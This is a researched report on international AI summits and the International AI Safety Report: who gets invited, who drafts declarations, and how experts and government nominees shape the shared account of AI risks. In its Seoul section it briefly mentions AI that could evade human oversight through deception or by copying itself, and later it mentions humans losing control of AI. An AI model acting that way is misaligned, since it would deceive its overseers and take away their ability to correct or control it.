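# Who takes part in international AI summits, and who writes the shared account of AI risks

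## How AI summits work and what a shared risk assessment is

An international AI summit is a meeting where governments, usually joined by AI companies and researchers, discuss how to manage artificial intelligence. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and South Korea, France and India hosted the next three. These four meetings form the host-led summit series. Since 2025 the United Nations has run a parallel process open to all 193 of its member states. Both the series and the UN process depend on some account of what researchers know about AI risks, what they dispute, and what nobody can yet measure. A shared risk assessment is a document of this kind that many governments accept as a common starting point.

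A handful of countries build nearly all frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Most governments have to decide what to do about systems made elsewhere, often relying on an account of the risks that others wrote. This raises the questions of who helps write that account and whether smaller countries change it. Smaller countries here are states with no leading AI developer and little diplomatic weight. Some, like Norway and Singapore, are rich, and many are poor.

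### Who decides who comes

The host government of an AI summit draws up the guest list, sets the agenda and circulates the first draft of any final text. Nobody has a right to attend, and a state that isn't invited cannot appeal. Summits have few of the formal procedures of a treaty conference, where governments negotiate a text that will bind the states that ratify it. At a treaty conference, any participating delegation may propose amendments, and the talks can last for years.

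The host chooses a summit's subject early. In September 2023 the British deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the UN General Assembly that the November summit would aim to pre-empt the risks of frontier AI (UN News, *World must pass 'AI stress test', UK Deputy PM says, announcing summit*, 2023). Later hosts could choose other subjects. In *Shaping the Road to the AI Impact Summit in India*, a report on a workshop held before the Indian summit, Komaitis and Hickock (2025) observed that each gathering "adopts its own structure, tone, and priorities", which makes it hard for one summit to build on the last.

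At a UN meeting of the whole membership, by contrast, every member state has a seat. When the General Assembly launched its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly forum, in New York in September 2025, any member state could put its name on the speakers' list. A concept note from the UN (2025) gave a single delegation three minutes and a delegation speaking for a group five, with an automatic microphone cut-off. The plenary was to last 125 minutes, enough for about forty full-length national statements, but companies and civil society groups were on the same list. Each member state therefore gets very little time to speak, which gives small delegations a reason to speak through a bloc.

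### What comes out at the end

A declaration is a non-binding text that governments negotiate and then choose whether to endorse. At a summit, invited governments can ask for changes to the host's draft, and the host decides which to accept. A government that dislikes the outcome can refuse to endorse it, but cannot normally stop the others from publishing it. A host will rewrite a paragraph to secure the endorsement of a major AI power, but has less reason to do so for a state whose absence few people would notice. Uninvited governments can at most endorse the finished text later, if the host allows it.

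A chair's summary is an account of a meeting that the chair or co-chairs issue alone. Other participants can supply material for it but have no power to add or remove a sentence, so one or two people can write the account of a very large meeting. For example, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) summarises a Geneva gathering of more than ten thousand people from around 170 countries, but only two people issued it, an Emirati regulator and France's AI envoy.

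Careful chairs word their summaries so that readers don't mistake them for negotiated agreements. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* presents the summary of the UN's 2026 Dialogue, in which the co-chairs "observed four areas of emerging convergence". That wording commits no government to anything. Other chairs write as if they speak for everyone. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) gives the text of a statement by the chair of a meeting that China hosted in Shanghai, which includes the line "We should be mindful of the security risks posed by AI". Because of the "we", a reader who missed the title could easily mistake the statement for a negotiated agreement.

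The rules of the UN Dialogue separate the two kinds of text. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325, each year's co-chairs draft their own summary. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in May 2027, must also hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. In those consultations, a state can object to a phrase and try to keep it out.

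A scientific assessment reviews existing research and reports what it supports. Experts write it, and its credibility depends on their independence. Resolution 79/325 calls for the UN's own panel of scientists to write a yearly report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that it may inform a decision without recommending one. Bodies differ widely in who can add or block words. Some let governments comment but leave the final wording to the authors. The UN's climate panel gives governments the most control over wording through line-by-line approval, in which government delegates must agree to every sentence of the summary. Governments can also influence an assessment earlier through government nomination, in which they propose the experts from whom a body chooses its authors or members.

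### The meetings since 2023

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunication agency, ITU, described the host-led series of summits as "the central venue for international collaboration on AI governance". By 2026 the series was competing with other meetings. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, counted meetings of the G7, the UN, the United States and China within about six weeks. Some organisers have also given up on negotiating a text. Organisers of the Bridgetown summit of November 2026 planned for only calls to action and pledges, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that the summit ended with a "Call to Action".

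| Date | Place | Host | Who could attend | Type of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | Host's guest list | Declaration |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | Host's guest list | Declaration |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris | France | Broad attendance, on the host's terms | Declaration |
| February 2026 | New Delhi | India | Broad attendance, on the host's terms | Declaration |
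| 25–26 June 2026 | Washington | United States (Pax Silica) | Partner and affiliated countries | Joint statement |
| 6–7 July 2026 | Geneva | United Nations | Every UN member state, plus other groups | Co-chairs' summary |
| 17–20 July 2026 | Shanghai | China | Guests of the host | Chair's statement |
| 23 November 2026 | Bridgetown | Barbados and the United Nations | Ministers, companies, safety institutes, experts | Call to action |

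### The count of 118 countries

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, looked at seven prominent AI governance initiatives from outside the UN and found that 118 states were party to none of them. That figure is often cited in arguments about AI summits. Seven states were party to all of the initiatives: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UN Secretary-General convened the advisory body in October 2023. According to the UN, it has 39 members from 33 countries, all serving in a personal capacity.

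The seven initiatives were:

- the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies (2019)
- the AI principles of the G20 (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul Ministerial Declaration (2024)

The 118 states included 48 of the 54 members of the UN's African group, 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, and 25 of the 33 in the Latin American and Caribbean group. The one remaining state was in the Eastern European group, and none were in the Western European and Others group.

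Some of this follows from the choice of sample. The seven states with a perfect score are the members of the G7, and because the list includes a G7 ministers' statement, probably no other state could have scored seven. The list also includes the G20 principles, and most states cannot join the G20. The count therefore measures membership of existing groups as well as exclusion from talks about AI.

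The advisory body stated that its count excluded UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, all of which came from organisations with near-universal membership. It also excluded regional initiatives, and it did not count a state as taking part just because the European Union or the African Union had done so. It noted that non-members may sign up to several of the selective initiatives, including the OECD principles, but doubted that this would widen representation fast enough. A state may therefore be missing because nobody invited it or because it never applied. The count stops in 2024, before the Paris and New Delhi summits and the start of the UN process.

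Endorsement is also a poor guide to authorship. A state that signed a finished text scores the same as the state that drafted it.

People who repeat the number often leave out these limits. The UN's own concept note for the 2025 launch meeting describes 118 countries as "entirely absent from prominent international AI governance initiatives", without mentioning the sample. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that by 2024 most states in Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean had not endorsed any of the main texts that richer countries had produced outside the UN.

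### Why a country without frontier AI has a stake

According to the UN panel's first report, as cited by Tanner and colleagues, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. The models that run on these machines are used almost everywhere. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, said before the Bridgetown summit that models may come from a couple of places but "the risk can travel anywhere". Gill said many countries cannot test models developed elsewhere or prepare for incidents such as cybersecurity breaches. Citing the World Bank, Gill said high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

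A government that cannot test AI models must rely on others' findings, so the contents of a shared assessment matter more to it than to the US or Chinese government. If the assessment covers only failures that appear in English and in rich countries, that government will prepare for the wrong ones. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) cites a brief in which the UN panel reports that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. The advisory body had found a similar skew in agendas. The major initiatives had given relatively little attention to discrimination against marginalised groups, access to computing power, control of training data and the use of AI in armed conflict, which were priorities in some regions. When the body surveyed experts about risks, those from the Western group also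 answered differently from the rest.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said in Bridgetown that small states often get no chance to "share perspective in the rules that affect them".

### Small meetings and open ones

A host can have good reasons to keep a meeting small, including speed. In 2024, when the United States announced the first gathering of a network of government AI safety institutes, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo spoke of AI's rapid pace and of coordination with "our allies and like-minded partners", Space War reported. The network's ten initial members included Kenya and Singapore, so a small meeting can still include smaller countries if the organiser wants them there. Officials are also more willing to discuss security weaknesses among governments they trust, and much of the technical expertise is concentrated in a few countries and companies. A short guest list also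 serves the host's own interests, because it makes it easier to keep to the host's subject and to announce a success on the last day.

Some evidence suggests that universal meetings struggle to agree on much. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, compared the statements countries made to the UN Dialogue and found little common ground on rights or basic principles of governance. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay grounded their positions in human rights law, while the statements of Japan, Türkiye and the main bloc of developing countries did not mention human rights. The scholars thought access to the technology was the only recurring theme that could produce commitments. A text that all states can accept may therefore cover access at length but danger only briefly.

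The advisory body answered that "selective plurilateralism", its term for small groups of states that choose their own members, can defeat its own purpose, because compatible rules, worldwide safety and a common understanding of the science all need the cooperation of states outside the group. States that do not think alike may also spot threats that allies miss. The body was not neutral, since the same report recommended a UN panel and a UN dialogue. Brookings' *The good, the not so good, and the ugly* objected in 2024 that a leaked draft of the report departed from an earlier promise to "make the most of the initiatives already underway".

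The case for a small group seems strong for a pact on chip supplies or a joint testing exercise. It is weaker for a shared risk assessment, because the assessment's usefulness depends on governments that did not write it accepting it.

### A test of influence

Attendance at a summit is easy to count, but it is a bad measure of influence. Komaitis and Hickock write, "Presence alone cannot be equated with meaningful participation." Under a stricter test, a smaller country shaped the account of AI risks only if a text, a membership rule or an agenda changed after it acted.

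Attendance and speeches do not pass this test. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, against three in 2017. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never before joined any discussion on AI. Both numbers are evidence of interest, and the second is also evidence of access, but neither shows that attendance or speeches changed any wording about risk. A draft declaration would pass if it gained a paragraph that a smaller state had proposed. A rule like the one in resolution 79/325, which requires one of the UN panel's two co-chairs to come from a developing country, would also pass if the record shows that smaller states pressed for it before it appeared.

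The test shows only that a change followed a request, which is weak evidence that the request caused it. Several governments may have asked for the same change, and a large one may have been the reason it was made. The test can also miss influence, because hosts rarely publish successive drafts, and a host that expects an objection may soften a line before anyone complains. A finding of influence deserves more confidence where drafts or negotiating records exist.

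Komaitis and Hickock also make the bolder claim that countries without fair access to computing power, research funding or technical infrastructure "cannot influence AI governance in ways that reflect their priorities". This is plausible as a general tendency, but one clear case of a state with almost no computing power getting a text changed in its favour would disprove it as a strict rule.

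## Bletchley Park and Seoul: summits by invitation

The British government announced its AI safety summit in June 2023 and opened formal talks with other countries in early September. Ministers met at Bletchley Park about eight weeks later. In that time, British officials had to settle the guest list, agree a declaration with the guests, and decide what to do about China.

### How Britain chose its guests

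The UK government described its criteria for invitations only in general terms. In its introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), it promised "a small number of countries" and other participants "who have already done thinking in this area". In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Rishi Sunak (2023) spoke of the "countries most advanced in using" AI. According to a written parliamentary answer of 23 October, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, officials also considered national security when choosing invitees. Emran Mian, the senior civil servant responsible for digital technologies, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the guest list was "a judgment about which countries are part of the conversation" (*Oral evidence*, 2023).

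A government could not have worked out from any of this whether it qualified for an invitation. Britain never published its reasons for inviting Rwanda and not South Africa, or for having Ukraine as the only guest from Eastern Europe. It did not publish the invitations either. When an MP asked for the invitation and attendance lists in November 2023, the minister pointed only to a list of those who attended, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). The official record therefore does not show whether an absent country declined or was never invited.

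The stated limit was around 100 participants. Matt Clifford, a technology investor and one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, gave the small venue and the wish for a focused meeting as the reasons. The limit meant "making very tough decisions about invitations", he wrote, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). He also said that only companies building the most powerful models would get a place.

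Neither limit held. The UK government's official list of confirmed attendees, also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), has 40 companies and industry bodies, among them Sony, Palantir and a trade association. It also has 46 academic and civil society organisations, seven multilateral bodies, and 27 governments besides Britain's. About 150 people came, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). A shortage of seats can explain why Britain did not invite 193 countries, but it explains less well why Britain stopped at 28 when there was room for 40 companies and industry bodies.

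### Who was there and who was not

The Bletchley Declaration lists 28 countries and the European Union as represented. The countries make up about one in seven UN members and are spread very unevenly across the UN's regional groups.

| UN regional group | UN members | At Bletchley | Share | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 3 | 6% | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 9 | 17% | China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates |
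| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 | 4% | Ukraine |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 2 | 6% | Brazil, Chile |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 13 | 45% | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, United Kingdom, United States |

(The table counts the United States and Türkiye in the Western group, as the UN does for elections.)

No country from the Caribbean, the Pacific islands or Central Asia attended. Eastern Europe had only one seat, but eleven of its states belong to the EU, which took part in its own right. The guest list did not include the Caribbean Community, the equivalent bloc for most Caribbean states. It included the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which is a body of the African Union, but not the African Union itself.

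Fifteen of the 28 countries were members of the G20, and Rwanda was the only low-income country. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described the guests as coming from "each region and income group". That is true of income groups only because of Rwanda, and of regions only if they are drawn very broadly.

The two official lists match except that the list of confirmed attendees, last updated the day before the summit, has New Zealand where the Declaration has Chile. New Zealand joined the Declaration almost a year later, in October 2024.

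### The dispute over China

China's was the only invitation that British ministers defended at length. It had been in doubt all summer. *UK and Japan spar over inviting China to global AI summit* (2023), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, described a disagreement with Japan in August. In September the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2023) argued that a global approach without China would have little effect, but that with China attending, the summit could no longer deal with governments' use of AI for domestic surveillance.

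The loudest opposition to China's invitation came from Sunak's own party. The former prime minister Liz Truss was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation and wrote to Sunak asking him to withdraw it, Forrest and Devlin (2023) reported in *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China*. Truss wanted Britain to work with allies instead, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023). The United States distanced itself from the invitation, with its ambassador in London telling Reuters, "This is the UK invitation, this is not the US," in a report carried by NDTV.

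The government justified inviting China by its AI capability. UK Parliament's *China* (2023), a written answer of 17 October, stated that Britain could not protect its public from AI risks while excluding one of the leading nations in the technology. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, repeated this to MPs after the summit, in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). This is a good reason for inviting China, but it could not justify inviting a country with no AI industry. Kenya and Rwanda must have been invited for some other reason, which ministers did not state.

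China was also only partly included. It attended the whole first day and endorsed the Declaration. On the second day Sunak chaired a closed session for "like-minded" governments and AI companies, while Donelan chaired a parallel meeting open to ministers from all 28 countries. China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, went to the parallel meeting but did not appear in the public events or the group photograph, according to Kontan's *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, a Reuters report. Journalists wondered whether China had refused to back the day's agreement on testing AI models before release. Clifford told the Commons committee that there had been no disagreement, because the organisers had decided early on not to discuss testing with China. Clifford said that Chinese AI companies did not serve Western customers and that the testing involved countries with long-standing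 security cooperation.

Bletchley had a broad meeting, which produced a general text, and a smaller one, where ten countries dealt directly with the companies. By Clifford's account, the governments in the testing agreement were the G7 countries plus Singapore, South Korea and Australia. China stayed outside it, as did Indonesia, the Philippines and every African, Latin American and South Asian guest. Some accounts of the summit get this wrong, including one from the Carnegie Endowment (2023), which praised Britain for persuading China, Brazil, India and Indonesia to sign the testing commitment.

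### What the Declaration contains

The 28 countries and the EU agreed the Declaration on the first day. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) covers two sets of risks. The first comes from AI already used in housing, jobs, health care and justice, and includes bias, loss of privacy, lack of transparency and deceptive content. The second comes from frontier AI, and consists of deliberate misuse and systems that do not behave as their makers intended. The governments were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems amplifying disinformation. They saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

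On the science, they agreed to work on identifying risks "of shared concern" and on building a "shared scientific and evidence-based understanding" of them. They also promised to support an "internationally inclusive" network of research on frontier AI safety. The text does not define "inclusive" or set a budget or deadline, beyond an intention to meet again in 2024. It also does not mention the first international report on AI safety, which ministers agreed to on the second day.

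The phrase "catastrophic harm" fairly clearly came from the summit's host. Two weeks before the summit, Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*, reported that Sunak wanted other governments to accept the phrase. It survived with small changes.

The Declaration's passage on development is the most likely to have come from a smaller country. It mentions "bridging the digital divide" and welcomes policies that could help developing countries with capacity-building, meaning the skills, computing power and institutions to use, test and regulate AI themselves. Kenya, Nigeria or Rwanda may well have asked for this, but so may India, Brazil or China. Wu told the opening session that countries of any size have "equal rights to develop and use AI". ITPro's *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides* also quotes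 Wu calling for developing countries to have more voice in AI governance. Britain may also have put the passage in its first draft, since such language is common in international texts. Clifford declined to discuss the negotiations when the Commons committee asked, and Britain has not released the drafts, so no wording in the Declaration can be traced to a smaller country on the public record.

The treatment of present-day harms is a similar case. Britain had planned a summit about misuse and loss of control, and its introduction to the event left bias, misinformation and job losses mainly to other international bodies. But the Declaration calls the present-day issues "critically important", which looks like a concession to someone. Clifford told the committee that the breadth of "safety" was one of the big questions the summit left open. But the United States also wanted a broad approach.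 Vice-President Kamala Harris was in London that day describing an American safety institute whose work would include algorithmic discrimination. A request from Washington would be enough to explain the change.

The Declaration left out some of what poorer countries cared about. Clifford described a division between "AI takers and AI makers", and said that the place of the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, "came up a lot". So did the concentration of the market in a few companies, and open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. The Declaration mentions neither of these two issues, but both appear in the chair's summary, which Britain wrote alone. The summary also records that unnamed "participants" raised the position of developing countries that lack the technology to build AI but will feel its effects. It names the Santiago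 Declaration, a Latin American and Caribbean text on AI, and the African Union's planned AI strategy.

Governments adopted the Declaration on the first day, so nothing a minister said at a roundtable that afternoon could change it. Countries had to influence it in the preceding weeks, through embassies and officials, where a large foreign ministry has a great advantage over a small one.

### Seoul, May 2024

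South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders met by video on the first day and ministers met in person on the second, and each meeting produced its own text.

Ten countries and the EU endorsed the leaders' text, the Seoul Declaration: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Clifford had named the same ten countries as parties to the testing agreement at Bletchley. The declaration named safety, innovation and inclusivity as goals for AI governance, but no country from Africa, Latin America or South Asia endorsed it. China did not take part in the leaders' session or endorse the text.

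The ministers' statement had wider support, from 27 countries and the EU. Mexico and New Zealand signed for the first time. Brazil, China and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign, although China sent a representative to the ministers' meeting. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed again, and again no Caribbean or Pacific island country did.

| Text | Countries, besides the EU | China | African countries |
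|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 | Endorsed | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Bletchley testing agreement, November 2023 | 10 | Not in the session | None |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | 10 | Not in the session | None |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 | Attended, did not sign | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda |

The ministers described the dangers more specifically than the Bletchley text had. They named AI that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and AI that could evade human oversight through deception or by copying itself. They agreed to work on thresholds beyond which such risks would count as severe. They also included passages on capacity-building and sharing AI's benefits, which present the same tracing problem as those in the Bletchley text. Sixteen companies made separate safety commitments in Seoul, including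 the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, although the Chinese government signed nothing at the summit.

### The network of safety institutes

At Bletchley, Britain and the United States had each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. In Seoul, the ten countries and the EU agreed to link such institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy had endorsed the Seoul agreement but were not separate members. Kenya was the only African member and the only one that had not endorsed the agreement.

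Kenya and Australia joined before they had their own institutes, so a working institute was evidently not a condition of entry. That makes it harder to argue that no other African country could have taken part.

In 2025 members of the network tested how well the safeguards of language models hold up in ten languages, including Kiswahili, which is widely spoken in Kenya and its neighbours. Kiswahili was probably included because Kenya is a member, since a group of rich countries seems unlikely to have picked it unprompted, but this is a guess. If it is right, the test is a better example of a smaller country affecting what others know about AI risks than anything in the two summits' declarations.

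The network still exists, but governments have changed its emphasis. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. At the start of 2026, Britain was its coordinator and Kenya was still its only African member. The new name fits a technical group that compares testing methods. A government outside the network can use the methods that members publish but has no say in which languages, models or dangers they test.

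### Was the Global South's presence symbolic?

Before the summit opened, Lehuedé, a researcher at Cambridge, argued that Sunak's "global" event would appeal only to a narrow set of countries, while China was already engaging with developing ones on AI governance. Other observers viewed Bletchley more favourably in comparison with earlier talks. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* noted that many of those talks took place in the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, which left the Global South out. Compared with them, a meeting that included Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and the Philippines was a step forward, and *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) called their inclusion "remarkable".

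The hosts defended the short guest list by arguing that it allowed them to move quickly and included the countries that mattered most. Donelan told MPs that a two-day meeting on a narrow subject could not include everybody, and that the signatories represented most of the world's population. The population argument is weaker than it sounds, because China and India alone have more than a third of the world's people. It shows that the largest countries attended, but has little bearing on the 165 that did not. Clifford's argument about speed is better. More powerful models were due in 2024, and he worried that the UN's new advisory body would be too slow, since "these things traditionally take a long time". Britain did get 28 governments, including the United States and China, to agree a text within about two months of opening formal talks, and a negotiation among 193 would almost certainly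 have taken longer.

This approach produced a vague text, which Clifford conceded had to stay "relatively high-level". The claim to have kept both powers together held for only six months, until China declined to sign in Seoul. One Caribbean and one Pacific island delegation would probably not have slowed the talks much, since the hardest disagreements Clifford described were about open-source models, the meaning of safety and the concentration of the industry. The need for speed justifies a short invitation list, but it does not explain why whole regions were missing from it.

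Judging by the published record, "symbolic" is a fair description of the smaller countries' part in the declarations, but it fits the second day's decision at Bletchley less well. That decision gave each of the 28 governments there the right to nominate an expert to advise on the new international report. Clifford said this would let them all "participate in an equal way". The invited governments thus gained a role in the process that would describe AI risks for every other country too.

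## The International AI Safety Report: experts write, governments comment

The report that ministers agreed to support at Bletchley is now called the International AI Safety Report. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. Two short updates followed in October and November 2025, and a second full edition in February 2026. Researchers write the text, and governments nominate experts who comment on it. Governments don't have to approve the wording, as they do line by line for the UN climate panel's summaries.

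### How Bengio became chair

Britain's science and technology department chose Yoshua Bengio to chair the report and commissioned him to do so. Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and sat on a UN scientific advisory body. In its summary of the summit, the UK government wrote that all the countries present welcomed the plan for a report, but it mentioned no vote on the chair or other candidates.

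Bengio has chaired every edition so far. Britain runs the secretariat with Mila, a Montreal research institute that Bengio belongs to. In January 2025 the UK government (2025) said it would keep this role until governments agreed on a "suitable long-term international home". Both were still running the secretariat when the 2026 edition came out.

### From first draft to final wording

The rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which formally applies to the interim report and the January 2025 edition. They set out the following steps:

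1. The chair decides the scope and appoints the writers, along with a group of senior advisers who guide them. The secretariat can suggest names.
2. Each government on the advisory panel nominates one person. The rules set no scientific qualification.
3. The panel meets at least twice, with the chair presiding, and gives feedback on drafts. The secretariat collects the comments and coordinates the edits.
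4. The chair and secretariat look for consensus. If they cannot find it, the chair decides.
5. The panel sees a near-final version. A member who still disagrees can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix.

The 2026 edition went through a similar process with more reviewers. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), outside specialists read early drafts, and then the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups reviewed a consolidated draft. The writers took up comments "where appropriate". Led by the chair, they "jointly had full discretion" over the content.

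A government's nominee can therefore comment, argue in meetings and put a dissent on record, but cannot insert or delete a sentence. At the review stage, Kenya's or Rwanda's nominee has about as much power over the text as a reviewer from Microsoft or OpenAI, except that the nominee has the right to a printed dissent. The UK government says the panel agreed to these rules. The rules do not require the secretariat to publish drafts or comments, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a nominee influenced the text.

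The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), is one of the few places where differing views are visible. It ends with a page of them, and both entries are from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee. Seoighe found the tone "excessively negative" and worried that it would weaken the report's effect on policymakers. He also wanted later editions to cover AI's effects on education and democratic processes, and to discuss human rights assessments before AI systems are put to use.

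The January 2025 edition states near the front that AI helps people and organisations most of the time, which the matching page of the interim report does not. This looks like a response to Seoighe, although other reviewers may have made the same complaint. The change is small, but it followed a documented request from a country with no leading AI developer. Neither full edition has a page of differing views. Nominees may have been satisfied, or they may have seen little point in a printed objection.

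### Thirty governments, then twenty-nine

The panel began with nominees from 30 countries, the 28 that signed the Bletchley Declaration plus Mexico and New Zealand. The UK government's membership list for the *International AI Safety Report*, last updated in July 2025, describes them as "the 30 nations that were invited" to the summit. This is the best available evidence of which countries were invited, a question that ministers avoided in 2023. If the description is accurate, Britain invited only these countries, so South Africa, Barbados and the other absent states did not decline an invitation.

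| Edition | Date | Countries | International organisations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 30 | EU, UN | |
| First full edition | January 2025 | 30 | EU, OECD, UN | OECD joined |
| First update | October 2025 | 30 | EU, OECD, UN | None |
| Second update | November 2025 | 30 | EU, OECD, UN | None |
| Second full edition | February 2026 | 29 | EU, OECD, UN | United States left |

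No country has joined since the interim report. The 2024 rules called for a review of the membership after every AI summit, and two more summits took place before the 2026 edition, but the guest list that Britain drew up in 2023 still determined which governments could comment. Some individual nominees changed. Australia and the Philippines had vacant seats in July 2025, and both countries were listed again by February 2026. Australia's new nominee was Liming Zhu of the national science agency, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

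In January 2025, about half of the 30 national nominees worked for ministries or other government bodies. Others were professors, and Japan's nominee came from Sony. The UK government expects nominees not only to comment but also to "share and promote the findings" at home.

The United States did not back the 2026 edition. In July 2025 it still had a nominee, a lawyer at the Department of Commerce. Both late 2025 updates gave the number of countries as 30, but the February 2026 edition leaves the United States out. Bengio has said the US government commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The government gave no public reason. It may have objected to the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international projects, as it did from the World Health Organization that January. China remained on the panel throughout.

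The US departure made little difference to how the report was written, because nominees had no veto and American researchers stayed on the writing team. It matters more for the report's standing as a shared risk assessment, because the country where most of the leading AI companies are based no longer backs it.

### Where the writers work

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) credits 96 experts for its first full edition: the chair, 30 writers, 32 senior advisers and 33 panel members. Only the panel members, about a third of the total, were nominated by governments or international organisations, and they were the ones who did not help draft the report.

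The table compares the two full editions, with the January 2025 figure first in each cell. It groups writers and advisers by their institution's location, and panel members by the country that nominated them. It leaves out Bengio and the nominees of international organisations.

| Region | Writers | Senior advisers | National nominees |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 / 11 | 11 / 9 | 1 / 0 |
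| United Kingdom | 5 / 11 | 5 / 4 | 1 / 1 |
| Rest of Western Europe and others | 6 / 7 | 6 / 5 | 12 / 12 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 2 / 1 | 3 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| Rest of Asia-Pacific | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 8 / 8 |
| Africa | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 3 / 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 |
| Eastern Europe | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Independent, international or unclear | 1 / 3 | 3 / 2 | – |
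| Total | 30 / 33 | 32 / 24 | 30 / 29 |

In both editions, nearly nine in ten writers worked at institutions in North America or Western Europe. Neither writing team had anyone at an institution in Africa, Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Counting by institution can hide a person's regional expertise. Jane Munga, a senior adviser who works on African technology policy, counts as American here because her employer, the Carnegie Endowment, is in Washington. Even so, the contrast with the panel is large. Countries outside the Western group supplied 16 of the 30 national nominees in January 2025, but only two of the 30 writers, both at institutions in China or Hong Kong.

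Part of the explanation is that a chair looking for people who study frontier AI will find most of them in a few places. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes universities in poorer countries that lack advanced computing resources, up-to-date curricula and specialised staff, and AI degree programmes that cluster in English-speaking countries. This explains a lopsided team better than a complete absence, because Brazil, Chile and India all nominated university researchers to the panel, so qualified people could be found.

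The group of outside reviewers was broader in 2026. Additions since the January 2025 list included the African Centre for Technology Studies, the Equiano Institute, the Indian industry association NASSCOM, and the technology companies Qhala (Kenya) and Digital Umuganda (Rwanda). Like the panel, the outside reviewers could comment.

### What counts as a risk

All editions deal with general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of tasks, and divide its risks into three groups. Malicious use is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for example through fraud, cyberattacks or biological weapons. Malfunctions are cases where a system fails or acts against its makers' intentions, including the extreme case where humans lose control of it. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across a society, even when no system is faulty and nobody means harm.

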